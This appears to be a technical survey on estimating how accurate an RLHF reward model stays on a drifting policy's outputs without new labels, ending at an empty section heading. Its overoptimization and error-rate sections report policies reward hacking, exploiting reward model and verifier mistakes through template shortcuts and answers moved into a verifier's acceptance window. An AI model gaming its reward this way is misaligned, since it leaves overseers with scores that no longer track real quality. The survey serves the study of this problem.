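# Estimating reward model accuracy on a policy's new outputs without labels

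## Reward models, policy drift and the accuracy to be estimated

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The model produces too many answers during training for people to read them all, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores in place of human ones. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

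In the last step, the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever produces the behavior. Its outputs change during training (policy drift), while the reward model usually stays the same. The reward model's developers checked its accuracy on outputs from the start of training. That accuracy may not hold for outputs the policy writes a few hundred updates later, and there is good evidence that it often falls.

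In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning a reward function from users and then optimizing it. They already wanted reward models that stay accurate on states the agent has never visited, but they knew of no principled way to build them. As a fallback, they suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing those to a person.

Fresh human labels would show how accurate the reward model still is, but collecting them costs money. Machine learning researchers have long had the same problem with ordinary classifiers, and they have built label-free estimators, which predict accuracy on new data from labeled old data and unlabeled new data. Whether these methods work for a reward model depends on what it computes.

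### From preference pairs to a score

The training data are preference pairs: two outputs for the same prompt, with a record of which one people (or a stand-in for them) preferred. The reward model reads a prompt and one output and returns a single number, r. Usually it is itself a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into that number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, links the numbers to preferences:

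P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose output a scores 1.2 and output b scores −0.2. The difference is 1.4, and sigmoid(1.4) is about 0.80, so the model's predicted probability that people prefer a is about 80%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). In the example, the loss is 0.22 if people preferred a and 1.62 if they preferred b, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes.

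Adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect in use, rather than by its raw scores.

The formula also rests on assumptions that real preferences often violate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, one number captures quality, only the difference in reward matters, and pairs are independent, with no effect of who did the labeling. Even where these assumptions hold, the formula treats each label as random. If 80% of people would prefer a, a perfect reward model still disagrees with one label in five on such pairs. A measured accuracy of 75% against individual human labels can therefore be closer to the highest achievable accuracy than it appears.

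Reward models also take other forms. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that return only a score from generative models, which write a critique first, and models that grade a whole answer from models that grade each step. It also separates all of these from rule-based checkers, such as a program that compares a final answer with the known solution. The estimators need only a score or a probability for each output, so the plain scoring model is the simplest case, but a generative judge also works if it produces one.

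### What reinforcement learning does with the score

During reinforcement learning the policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Left alone, this can push the policy into text that scores well and reads badly. Most RLHF implementations as of 2026 therefore subtract a penalty, according to Lambert, and maximize

average r(x, y) − β · KL(current policy ‖ initial policy).

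Here x is the prompt, y the output and β the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To estimate it, developers sample many outputs from the current policy, subtract each output's log probability under the initial policy from its log probability under the current policy, and average the differences. An output that has become 20 times as likely contributes log 20, about 3.0. The penalty is largest when the policy favors text that the initial policy would hardly ever have produced.

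The penalty slows drift without removing its direction. The penalized objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of an output is proportional to

(probability under the initial policy) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

With β = 0.5, for example, if one output scores a point higher than another, optimization multiplies the ratio of the first's probability to the second's by e², about 7.4. The factor is the same whether the extra point reflects real quality or overstatement, the amount by which an output's score exceeds its true quality on a common scale. Policy drift therefore favors outputs that the reward model overrates, whereas a new camera in a hospital's scanner changes a model's inputs without favoring its errors. Past some point, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model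 does worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the policy does improve at what the reward model measures, but that measure no longer tracks the goal.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) connects this exponential tilting of the initial policy to importance weighting, a classical correction for data from the wrong distribution. The new policy's probability for any output is the initial policy's probability multiplied by a factor of known form, which a developer with both policies can compute.

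### Ranking a pair as a two-class problem

Label-free estimators come from work on classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. A reward model produces scores, but comparing the scores of two outputs is a classification. For a prompt and two outputs in a fixed order, the class is 1 if people prefer the first output and 0 if they prefer the second. The margin is the first score minus the second. Its sign gives the predicted class, and its size gives the confidence, sigmoid(|margin|), which runs from 50% for a tie toward 100%.

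Datasets often list the preferred output first, which would put every example in class 1 and leave nothing to classify. Shuffling the order within each pair fixes this and makes the two classes equally common on average. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for quantifying uncertainty in reward models, explains that the shuffle is harmless because a swapped pair is the same example with its label inverted, so the classes are interchangeable and have the same error rate.

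Because the classes are balanced, estimators also don't need to correct for changes in class frequency. A disease classifier, for example, can lose accuracy simply because the disease has become more common. With shuffled pairs, each class makes up half of any dataset, so blind guessing is always 50% accurate.

The symmetry holds automatically only when the reward model scores each output separately. Language models that answer a multiple-choice question about an output, or compare two outputs side by side, can be sensitive to the order of the options. Averaging over both orders restores the symmetry.

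### Accuracy, calibration and the gold reward

Pair accuracy is the share of output pairs, drawn from a stated source, in which the reward model scores the preferred output higher. (*RewardUQ* calls this "win rate".) In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define accuracy only relative to a particular distribution of output pairs. They note that public benchmarks contain outputs from other models, whereas training applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs on the training prompts. If the two sets of outputs differ much, the benchmark figure can mislead.

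Pair accuracy leaves some things out even when the pairs come from the right source. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy poorly, because scores that are too close together give the policy almost no gradient to follow. Pair accuracy also misses uniform errors. If the reward model overstates all of the current policy's outputs for a prompt by two points, the margins between them stay the same, and so does pair accuracy. Some popular algorithms subtract the prompt's average score before each update, so this overstatement would not change their updates, but it would make progress look better than it is. Pairing current outputs with outputs from the initial policy could reveal it.

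A reward model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) explains calibration with weather forecasts: it should rain on 30% of the days for which the forecast gives a 30% probability of rain. Likewise, among pairs on which a reward model has 80% confidence, the higher-scored output should be the preferred one in 80%. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one groups the pairs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the pairs.

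An invented case shows the sum:

| Bin | Share of pairs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins | 60% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Large margins | 40% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052. About three quarters of it comes from the large margins, where the reward model is most overconfident.

Reward models do reasonably well by this measure on fixed benchmarks. The models that *RewardUQ* examined most closely for calibration, built on small open language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, stayed below 0.1. Thies and colleagues found that, among models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, better-calibrated ones also tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where one small mistake can ruin an answer.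 Bradley-Terry training encourages calibration on the training pairs, since its loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. However, calibration on those pairs does not guarantee calibration on the policy's new outputs.

To find out what happens on those, researchers need something to check the reward model against. In experiments they use a gold reward: a stronger model or an answer key that stands in for human judgment. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems. Their reward was the probability, according to a larger model that never saw the reference answers, that the final answer was correct. They also logged the answer key's verdict on every output without letting it influence this training. Over 25,600 outputs sampled as the policy changed, the expected calibration error was 0.074. For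 a judge built on the same underlying model, with probabilities taken directly from its next-word predictions, it was 0.141. (These figures concern single answers, not pairs, but the calculation is the same.)

A gold reward can come from an answer key or a stronger model, but answer keys exist mainly for tasks where a rule-based checker could replace the reward model, and stronger models also make mistakes. Good results against a gold reward therefore don't establish that an estimator is accurate when people judge the outputs.

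### The estimation problem

At some step t of training, a developer has the following to work with:

- the reward model, which can score any output;
- labeled preference pairs from the initial policy (the source data);
- as many unlabeled outputs of the current policy as computing time allows (the target data).

The developer wants to estimate the pair accuracy at step t, which is the probability that the reward model gives the better of two outputs the higher score when both are drawn independently from the current policy for a random training prompt. The developer has no labels for the current policy's outputs.

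Tang, Chen and He (2026) formalise this situation in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. The reward model's training data come from one distribution of prompt-output pairs and the current policy produces another, but the same fixed, unknown true reward applies to both. The pairs therefore change in frequency while the correct label for any given pair stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. The assumption of a fixed true reward fails if people's standards change between the old labels and the new outputs, for instance because new annotators follow different guidelines.

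The source data are rarely as simple as the list suggests. Tang and colleagues observe that the preference data often come from a mixture of models, and the prompts may differ as well. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes the classical arrangement, in which the reward model and policy start from the same distribution of outputs. A developer who downloads a finished reward model may have no labeled pairs from the initial policy and would have to collect some before training begins.

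Even when a developer samples as many outputs as computing time allows, the sample should be spread over many prompts. Eight outputs for one prompt make 28 pairs, but because those pairs share a prompt, they carry much less information than 28 pairs from different prompts. In the error bounds of Tang and colleagues, extra outputs per prompt do not reduce the error from having too few prompts.

The developer also wants pair accuracy for each kind of output, because an overall figure can hide large differences. Suppose pair accuracy is 75% overall, but 85% on four fifths of the pairs and 35% on the rest. On that last fifth the reward model is worse than a coin toss, and training on it pushes the policy toward worse outputs. Agnihotri and Kapoor met a milder version of this problem. When they trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, their reward gave answers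 an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but the true share was 0.17. Liu and colleagues report that reward models lose accuracy when the subject, the difficulty or the format of the reasoning shifts, so those are three sensible ways to divide the outputs.

Labeling becomes expensive when accuracy is broken down by kind of output. Four hundred fresh labels are enough to estimate an accuracy near 75% to within about four percentage points. The same precision for each of ten kinds of output takes 4,000 labels, and the policy will have changed by the next checkpoint.

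Four families of methods are intended to work without new labels, though direct tests on reinforcement learning runs are scarce. Reweighting methods weight each old labeled pair according to how likely the current policy would be to produce it. Confidence methods estimate accuracy from the sizes of the reward model's margins on new pairs, usually after a correction fitted on old ones. Comparison methods run several reward models on the same new pairs and infer accuracy from how often the models agree. Methods for flagging unfamiliar outputs look for individual outputs that are unlike the source data, or whose scores change under small edits that should not matter.

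## How reward accuracy changes as the policy changes

All four families are meant to predict something that researchers can measure directly if they have a gold reward or can pay for labels. Most published measurements track average scores, fewer track error rates, and hardly any follow pair accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. The results vary widely, from some reward models that fail within a few hundred updates to at least one that held up well.

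### Overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models on the preferences of a fixed gold reward model and optimized policies against the trained models. They then measured the gold reward as the policies' KL divergence from the initial policy increased. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then fell while the trained reward model's score kept rising.

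The amount of preference data behind the reward model affects how far optimization can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of labeled comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. Once K passes log M, further optimization brings no more gain and risks a decline. The logarithm makes extra labels a slow remedy. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, which supports a gain only about 12% larger.

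In simulations with a gold reward, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining the reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning also reduced overoptimization from round to round, though the improvement began to level off after three. This is consistent with the view in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that overoptimization is covariate shift acting on a reward model that cannot match the true reward everywhere.

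Newer kinds of reward produce the same curve. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a list of criteria, a language model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way on medical prompts. Every 20 steps, they had two judges grade its answers to a separate set of 1,000 hard medical questions. One was the judge used in training. The other was stronger and about 20 times as expensive, and its score served as the gold reward. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 points to 44. In a similar run on science prompts, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

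The gold judge also makes mistakes. If it were only too strict, the whole gold curve would be lower, but it would not turn down while the other curve rose. Yang and colleagues concede that the downturn could occur if the gold judge's errors changed with the policy. They therefore also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the policy's writing changed. Both analyses gave evidence of template-like shortcuts.

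They also tracked the fraction of criteria that the training judge marked as met but the gold judge rejected. Between steps 400 and 600 of the medical runs, it averaged 40% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 58% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Reward on the training prompts was 97% to 98% over the same steps, so the reward that training maximized did not reveal this disagreement.

### Error rates measured during training

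A reward model can overrate a policy's outputs on average and still rank most pairs correctly, so overoptimization curves are weak evidence about pair accuracy. Studies that log individual errors come closer to measuring it. Most of them concern verifiers, programs or models that mark an answer as right or wrong.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, notes that nearly all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs. It does cite one verifier that, without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's, presumably because a better model's wrong answers are harder to spot. A policy trained against that verifier differs from a stronger generator, though, because its training directly rewards wrong answers that the verifier misses.

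*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests the effect of that incentive. In one experiment, the verifier was designed to accept wrong answers that fell within an interval around the right one. During training, the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts) rose close to 1 because the policy moved its wrong answers into the interval, while the verifier stayed the same. The experimenters then halved the interval and placed it on one side of the right answer, so the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training. The false positive rate again approached 1, and the policy ended up worse than it had with the wider interval. Ranking two verifiers by their error rates at the start of training can therefore put them in the wrong order.

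Training can also go smoothly for a long time before a verifier fails. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a stronger language model re-graded answers to 1,000 training problems at every checkpoint to provide a gold reward. The rewards from one model-based verifier, which had done well on static tests, tracked the gold reward for about 450 iterations. The two then diverged sharply, and the policy eventually collapsed. A rule-based verifier in the same comparison tracked the gold reward throughout.

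The best counterexample is Agnihotri and Kapoor's mathematics run, in which the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. Over the whole run, a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher reward than a randomly chosen wrong one 95.6% of the time. In the separate run on hard problems, that figure was 89%, and the judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout.

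These numbers are encouraging, but they come from favorable conditions. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, the answers were objectively right or wrong, and the run was short. The gold score in Yang and colleagues' medical run was also still rising at step 100. The 95.6% also mixes answers to different problems, and ranking a correct answer to an easy problem above a wrong answer to a hard one is easier than comparing two attempts at the same problem. When only one of eight attempts at a problem was correct, the judge ranked it highest 59.3% of the time, which is well above the 12.5% expected by chance but still means many errors in the comparisons that the training algorithm uses.

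Some studies infer a loss of accuracy from a change in the reward model's scores. Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, sampled two outputs for each of 1,000 prompts as training went on, and found that the margin between the two scores shrank. They conclude that the reward model gradually stops telling outputs apart. Their own diversity measurements suggest another explanation, which is that the policy's outputs became more alike. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a measure of similarity between outputs rose from 0.07 to 0.47 on harmlessness prompts, and nearly identical outputs should get nearly identical scores. Any method based on margins still has to handle the smaller margins, but without labels they don't show that the rankings got worse.

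Published measurements of pair accuracy across the checkpoints of a run are hard to find. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) came close to measuring this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used those judges to train policies on pairs freshly sampled from the current policy. They scored the policies with Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a single number, and fitted one set of ratings to the training judge's verdicts and another to those of a larger gold judge. In one run, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to about 500 by step 460. They also tried to measure how often the two judges agreed on individual pairs, but decided not to rely on the result because they could not reliably match the stored verdicts to particular outputs.

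### Old outputs and the policy's own

A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on whose outputs it ranks, even before reinforcement learning begins. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs. Some pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of outputs from other models, and the rest came from the initial policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A gold reward model labeled all the pairs. The table gives each reward model's pair accuracy on both sources.

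| Training prompts with pairs from the initial policy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the initial policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A developer who trained and tested a reward model only on the public data would report 76.2% accuracy. But its accuracy on the outputs that reinforcement learning would start from was 58.7%, not far above guessing.

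Only part of the 17.5-point difference comes from training on mismatched data. Even the reward model trained entirely on the initial policy's pairs ranked just 66.0% of them correctly. Two outputs of the same model are probably closer in quality than outputs of two different models, which makes them harder to rank. By this rough estimate, the mismatch explains about 7 points and harder pairs about 10. Mixing the two sources was a good compromise, since using the initial policy's pairs for half the prompts raised accuracy on those pairs by 5.3 points and barely changed accuracy on the public pairs.

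Reward models that were accurate on the public pairs but inaccurate on the policy's own tended to train poor policies and to cause reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. These accuracy figures are from the start of training, and Razin and colleagues did not report how accuracy changed at later checkpoints.

### How the choice of pairs changes the answer

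Suppose a policy learns a trick, such as a confident closing summary, that raises reward model scores without making outputs better. A share p of its outputs use the trick. When both outputs in a pair use it, or neither does, the reward model ranks them correctly 75% of the time. When only one does, the reward model nearly always scores that one higher and ranks the pair correctly only 10% of the time.

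If both outputs come from the current policy, the chance that exactly one of them uses the trick is 2p(1 − p). Pair accuracy is then

0.75 − 0.65 × 2p(1 − p).

Now pair a current output with one from the initial policy, which never uses the trick. Exactly one output uses the trick with probability p, and pair accuracy is

0.75 − 0.65p.

| Share of outputs using the trick | Two current outputs | One current and one initial output |
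|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 63% | 68.5% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 95% | 69% | 13% |

As the policy uses the trick more often, accuracy on pairs of current outputs falls below chance and then recovers. It recovers because the policy ends up using the trick almost every time, which leaves few pairs where only one output uses it and the reward model can be misled. The reward model itself hasn't improved. A developer who checked accuracy when 5% of outputs used the trick, and again when 95% did, would get 69% both times and could conclude that nothing had happened. Accuracy on pairs of a current and an initial output falls to 13%.

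Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Common training algorithms compare several current outputs for the same prompt, so accuracy on pairs of current outputs indicates the quality of the next update. Accuracy on pairs of current and initial outputs shows whether the reward model can still detect overall improvement in the policy. Initial outputs take little space to store, so a developer can estimate both.

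Policies do become this uniform. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its best checkpoint began with the same line. The gold judge rated those stories highly, so the shared opening is not necessarily a trick in the sense used here. But if the reward model overrates a habit that spreads this far, pairs of current outputs will hardly reveal it.

Measured accuracy also depends, to a lesser degree, on how the pairs are chosen. Pairs of two strong outputs are harder to rank than random pairs, many of which contain one obviously better output. A developer who compares accuracy across checkpoints has to draw the pairs the same way each time, or the change in sampling will look like a change in the reward model.

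### Accuracy and overstatement can part ways

Pair accuracy misses uniform errors, so overstatement must be measured separately. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines a policy's overstatement as its average score minus its average true reward, with both on the same scale. Subtracting the initial policy's overstatement removes any constant error present from the start and leaves the part that training added.

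Training can add overstatement without changing accuracy at all. Suppose that for a given prompt, the quality q of the initial policy's outputs follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance s². The reward model's error e is independent of quality and also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance v². The score is r = q + e. Write ρ for the correlation between score and quality:

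ρ = s / √(s² + v²).

For two outputs drawn independently, the difference in score and the difference in quality have the same correlation ρ. By a standard formula for Gaussian variables, they have the same sign with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

This is the pair accuracy. If quality and error have equal variances, ρ is about 0.71 and pair accuracy is exactly 75%.

Training the policy to the exact solution of the penalized objective multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). Since r = q + e, this factor splits into exp(q/β) × exp(e/β). Multiplying a Gaussian distribution by such a factor shifts its mean without changing its variance, so mean quality rises by s²/β and mean error by v²/β. Quality and error also stay independent. The correlation ρ depends only on the variances, so pair accuracy among the new policy's outputs is still 75%.

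With both variances equal to 1 and β = 0.5, the average score rises by 4 points, 2 from better quality and 2 from overstatement. Comparing current outputs with initial ones doesn't reveal the overstatement either. Pair accuracy on those comparisons rises to about 93%, because the current output is better in most pairs and the reward model scores it higher. Even with a perfect estimate of either accuracy figure, the developer would still overestimate the progress by a factor of two.

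In this example, quality keeps rising however strong the optimization gets, so independent Gaussian errors can't explain the declines that Yang and colleagues measured. Explaining them requires another kind of error, such as rewarding a trick that lowers quality each time the policy uses it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used similar Gaussian assumptions to derive how much overoptimization to expect at a given accuracy. But when they tested actual reward models, ones with similar accuracy behaved quite differently under optimization.

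### Accuracy as a predictor of training outcomes

Pair accuracy gives some information about how well training will turn out, so an estimate of it is somewhat useful even without a measure of overstatement. Wen and colleagues built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, and let each in turn serve as the gold reward for the other nine. They compared each reward model's accuracy with how much its policy improved under the gold reward. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.61 for reinforcement learning and 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of several outputs.

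Drawing the test pairs from the model about to be trained made little difference, with correlations of 0.65 for reinforcement learning and 0.64 for best-of-n sampling. The quality of the outputs in the pairs mattered more. For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the preferred output was among the best available and the rejected one was of middling quality. Wen and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy toward high-quality outputs, so the reward model's errors on those outputs matter more. If so, a check on old pairs should at least give more weight to pairs with better outputs.

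In other experiments, accuracy predicted much less. Razin and colleagues measured how much each of their reward models had improved the policy's gold reward after one pass through the training prompts. This improvement had a correlation of −0.28 with accuracy on the initial policy's pairs and −0.51 with accuracy on public pairs. It had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores, which reflects how far apart the reward model places the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94. The negative correlations are partly due to the inclusion of a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores Razin and colleagues had deliberately squeezed together. One pass is also early in training, and with more passes, inaccurate reward models tend to stop improving the policy sooner or start making it worse.

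Raychev and colleagues found cases where the more accurate judge trained the worse policy, even without compressing any scores. Judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge on held-out pairs more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained by the immediate judges reached a higher peak. Similarly, a checkpoint of one reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. The gold judge was itself an immediate judge from the same model family, so it may have favored policies trained by similar judges. When a different model compared the best stories from each side, the policies trained by immediate judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to half to show which side was better.

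Accuracy may poorly predict how well a policy learns because it counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show mathematically, for a simplified policy, that errors differ in their effects. An output that scores below the policy's current average generally loses probability anyway, so its exact score hardly matters. Some errors speed up learning. For example, when a mediocre output is much more likely than the best one, an accurate reward can make the policy favor the mediocre output for a long time, whereas a reward model that wrongly gives it a very low score prevents this delay.

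They used this analysis to define a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected output still scores below the policy's average. They tested it by training four language models with each of 13 reward models. It usually predicted the improvement in gold reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. The 13 reward models were ready-made and differed in many respects, while those of Wen and colleagues differed mainly in label noise, which may explain why accuracy was more predictive in the earlier study. A developer choosing among downloaded reward models is in the situation where accuracy was less predictive.

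Harm-aware accuracy also changes as the policy does, even on a fixed set of labeled pairs. As the policy's average score rises, more rejected outputs fall below it, so fewer of the reward model's errors count against it. A developer can compute the policy's average score from unlabeled outputs at any checkpoint, but still needs labels to know which output in each new pair is better.

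## What unlabeled outputs can and cannot reveal about accuracy

A developer can use unlabeled outputs to see how the policy's writing has changed and how the reward model scores it, but not which output in a pair people would prefer. Every label-free estimate of accuracy therefore depends on an assumption about how the missing labels relate to existing ones.

### The impossibility result

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves when a classifier's accuracy can be determined without target labels. The result assumes that the exact distributions of the labeled source data and the unlabeled target inputs are known, which is more information than any developer has. Under that assumption, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target data is identifiable (the available information allows only one value) if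 and only if that information, together with any assumptions about the shift, determines the probability of each label for each target input.

Anyone who knows which inputs occur and how likely each label is for each of them can compute the accuracy of any classifier. But if two different sets of label probabilities, A and B, both fit everything known, no estimator can be right for every classifier in both cases. One can then build a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever A makes class 1 more likely than B does, and class 1 wherever A makes it less likely. This classifier makes more errors if A is true than if B is true. An estimator receives the same data in both cases and returns the same answer, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

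So no estimator works for every kind of shift. Estimating accuracy is also, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for the new data, because a developer who could determine every possible reward model's accuracy from unlabeled outputs could pick the most accurate one.

The proof uses a classifier chosen to make the two errors differ. For a particular reward model, the differences between A and B might cancel, but a developer needs labels to find out whether they do.

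More unlabeled data doesn't help either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels. Extra target inputs give a better picture of which inputs occur, but can't show which possible labeling is true. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example with two features where no amount of labeled source data and unlabeled target data can show which feature determines the target labels. Something similar could happen with preference pairs. If the longer answer in the old pairs is nearly always the more thorough one, the labels can't show whether people like length or thoroughness. The difference matters when a policy learns to write long, empty answers.

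### One set of unlabeled data, two error rates

Garg and colleagues illustrate the result with inputs that consist of a single number, x. Inputs from class 0 follow a bell curve around one mean, and inputs from class 1 follow a bell curve around another, both with variance 1. Class 0 makes up a share α of the source data. The target inputs come from the same two curves, but with a share β from the first. Two explanations fit these data equally well:

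- Under label shift, each class looks as it did before, but the classes have become more or less common.
- Under covariate shift, each value of x has the same label probabilities as before, but some values have become more or less common.

To put numbers on this, let the means be −1 and +1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, and let the classifier predict class 1 whenever x is above 0.5. On the source data it is wrong 18.8% of the time. Under label shift, 90% of the target inputs belong to class 0, of which 6.7% lie above the cut-off, and 10% belong to class 1, of which 30.9% lie below it. The error is

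0.9 × 0.067 + 0.1 × 0.309 = 0.091, or 9.1%.

Under covariate shift, the error rate is the source probability of a wrong prediction at each x, averaged over the target inputs, which comes to 18.0%. The two explanations also differ on individual inputs. At x = 0.5, the probability of class 1 is 73% under covariate shift and 23% under label shift. An estimator that gives the correct error rate under one explanation is off by a factor of two under the other.

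The two errors are both 15.9% when α = 0.5 and the cut-off is midway between the means. Garg and colleagues' claim that the errors differ for every classifier is therefore slightly too strong, and their derivation contains a sign error. The general result still holds, because it requires only one classifier for which the errors differ.

### Preference pairs favor covariate shift

The way preference pairs are labeled nearly guarantees covariate shift, meaning that a new policy changes which outputs appear but not which of two given outputs annotators prefer. Annotators see the text and usually not the model that wrote it, so their preference doesn't depend on the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses this fact. When it divides the probability of a labeled pair under the new policy by its probability under the old one, the term for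 human preference appears in both and cancels.

Under label shift, the classes change in frequency but the distribution of pairs within each class stays the same. Shuffling the order within each pair rules this out, because it keeps the two classes equally common. With both the frequencies and the distributions within each class fixed, the overall distribution of pairs would also stay the same, but the policy's outputs have visibly changed.

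Under covariate shift, the old labels determine the new accuracy, which avoids the impossibility result, provided that every input that occurs in the target data is also possible in the source data. Garg and colleagues require this condition, called overlap.

### The missing overlap

Overlap also holds in theory. As *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* notes, a language model gives every possible output a probability above zero, so the initial policy could have written anything the current one writes. But an output with a tiny probability won't be in any dataset that people have labeled. If the current policy makes each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 500-token output 10% more likely than the initial policy did, the whole output becomes 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰, times as likely.

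Long outputs rarely repeat word for word, so a useful notion of overlap has to concern kinds of output. In Garg and colleagues' version, if some summary of the input contains everything relevant to the label, only the summaries need to overlap. An output with new wording is then not a problem if its summary is familiar. Such a summary is hard to find. The reward model's score, the obvious candidate, fails when a policy exploits the reward model, because the policy does so through qualities that people care about and the score leaves out.

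The problem is worse for pairs of outputs. Suppose one in 1,000 of the initial policy's outputs has some habit, such as citing invented sources, and people have labeled 10,000 pairs of these outputs. About 20 pairs contain one output with the habit, which is enough to estimate accuracy on such pairs to within roughly ten percentage points. The expected number of pairs in which both outputs have the habit is 0.01, so the labeled data almost certainly contain none. If training raises the habit to half of all outputs, both outputs will have it in a quarter of the new pairs.

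When the old data cover only some of the new pairs, the old labels can only set limits on accuracy. Suppose 60% of the new pairs are of kinds that the old data cover well, and the reward model ranks 80% of those correctly. Its accuracy on all the new pairs is then between 48%, if it ranks all the other pairs wrong, and 88%, if it ranks them all correctly. The unlabeled outputs can't narrow that range without a further assumption.

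Tang and colleagues express the same problem as a bound on the reward model's error. The bound combines the error on the reward model's training distribution with a coverage coefficient, which measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. If the policy often writes outputs that are rare in the training data, the coefficient is large, and the reward model can have a large error on new outputs even when its error on the training distribution is small.

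Garg and colleagues' experiments show a similar effect for images. On one dataset, a reweighting estimate of accuracy was off by an average of 11 points when the target images showed the same subtypes of each class as the training images, and 22 points when they showed new subtypes. Every other method tested also did worse on new subtypes.

### When the labels change as well

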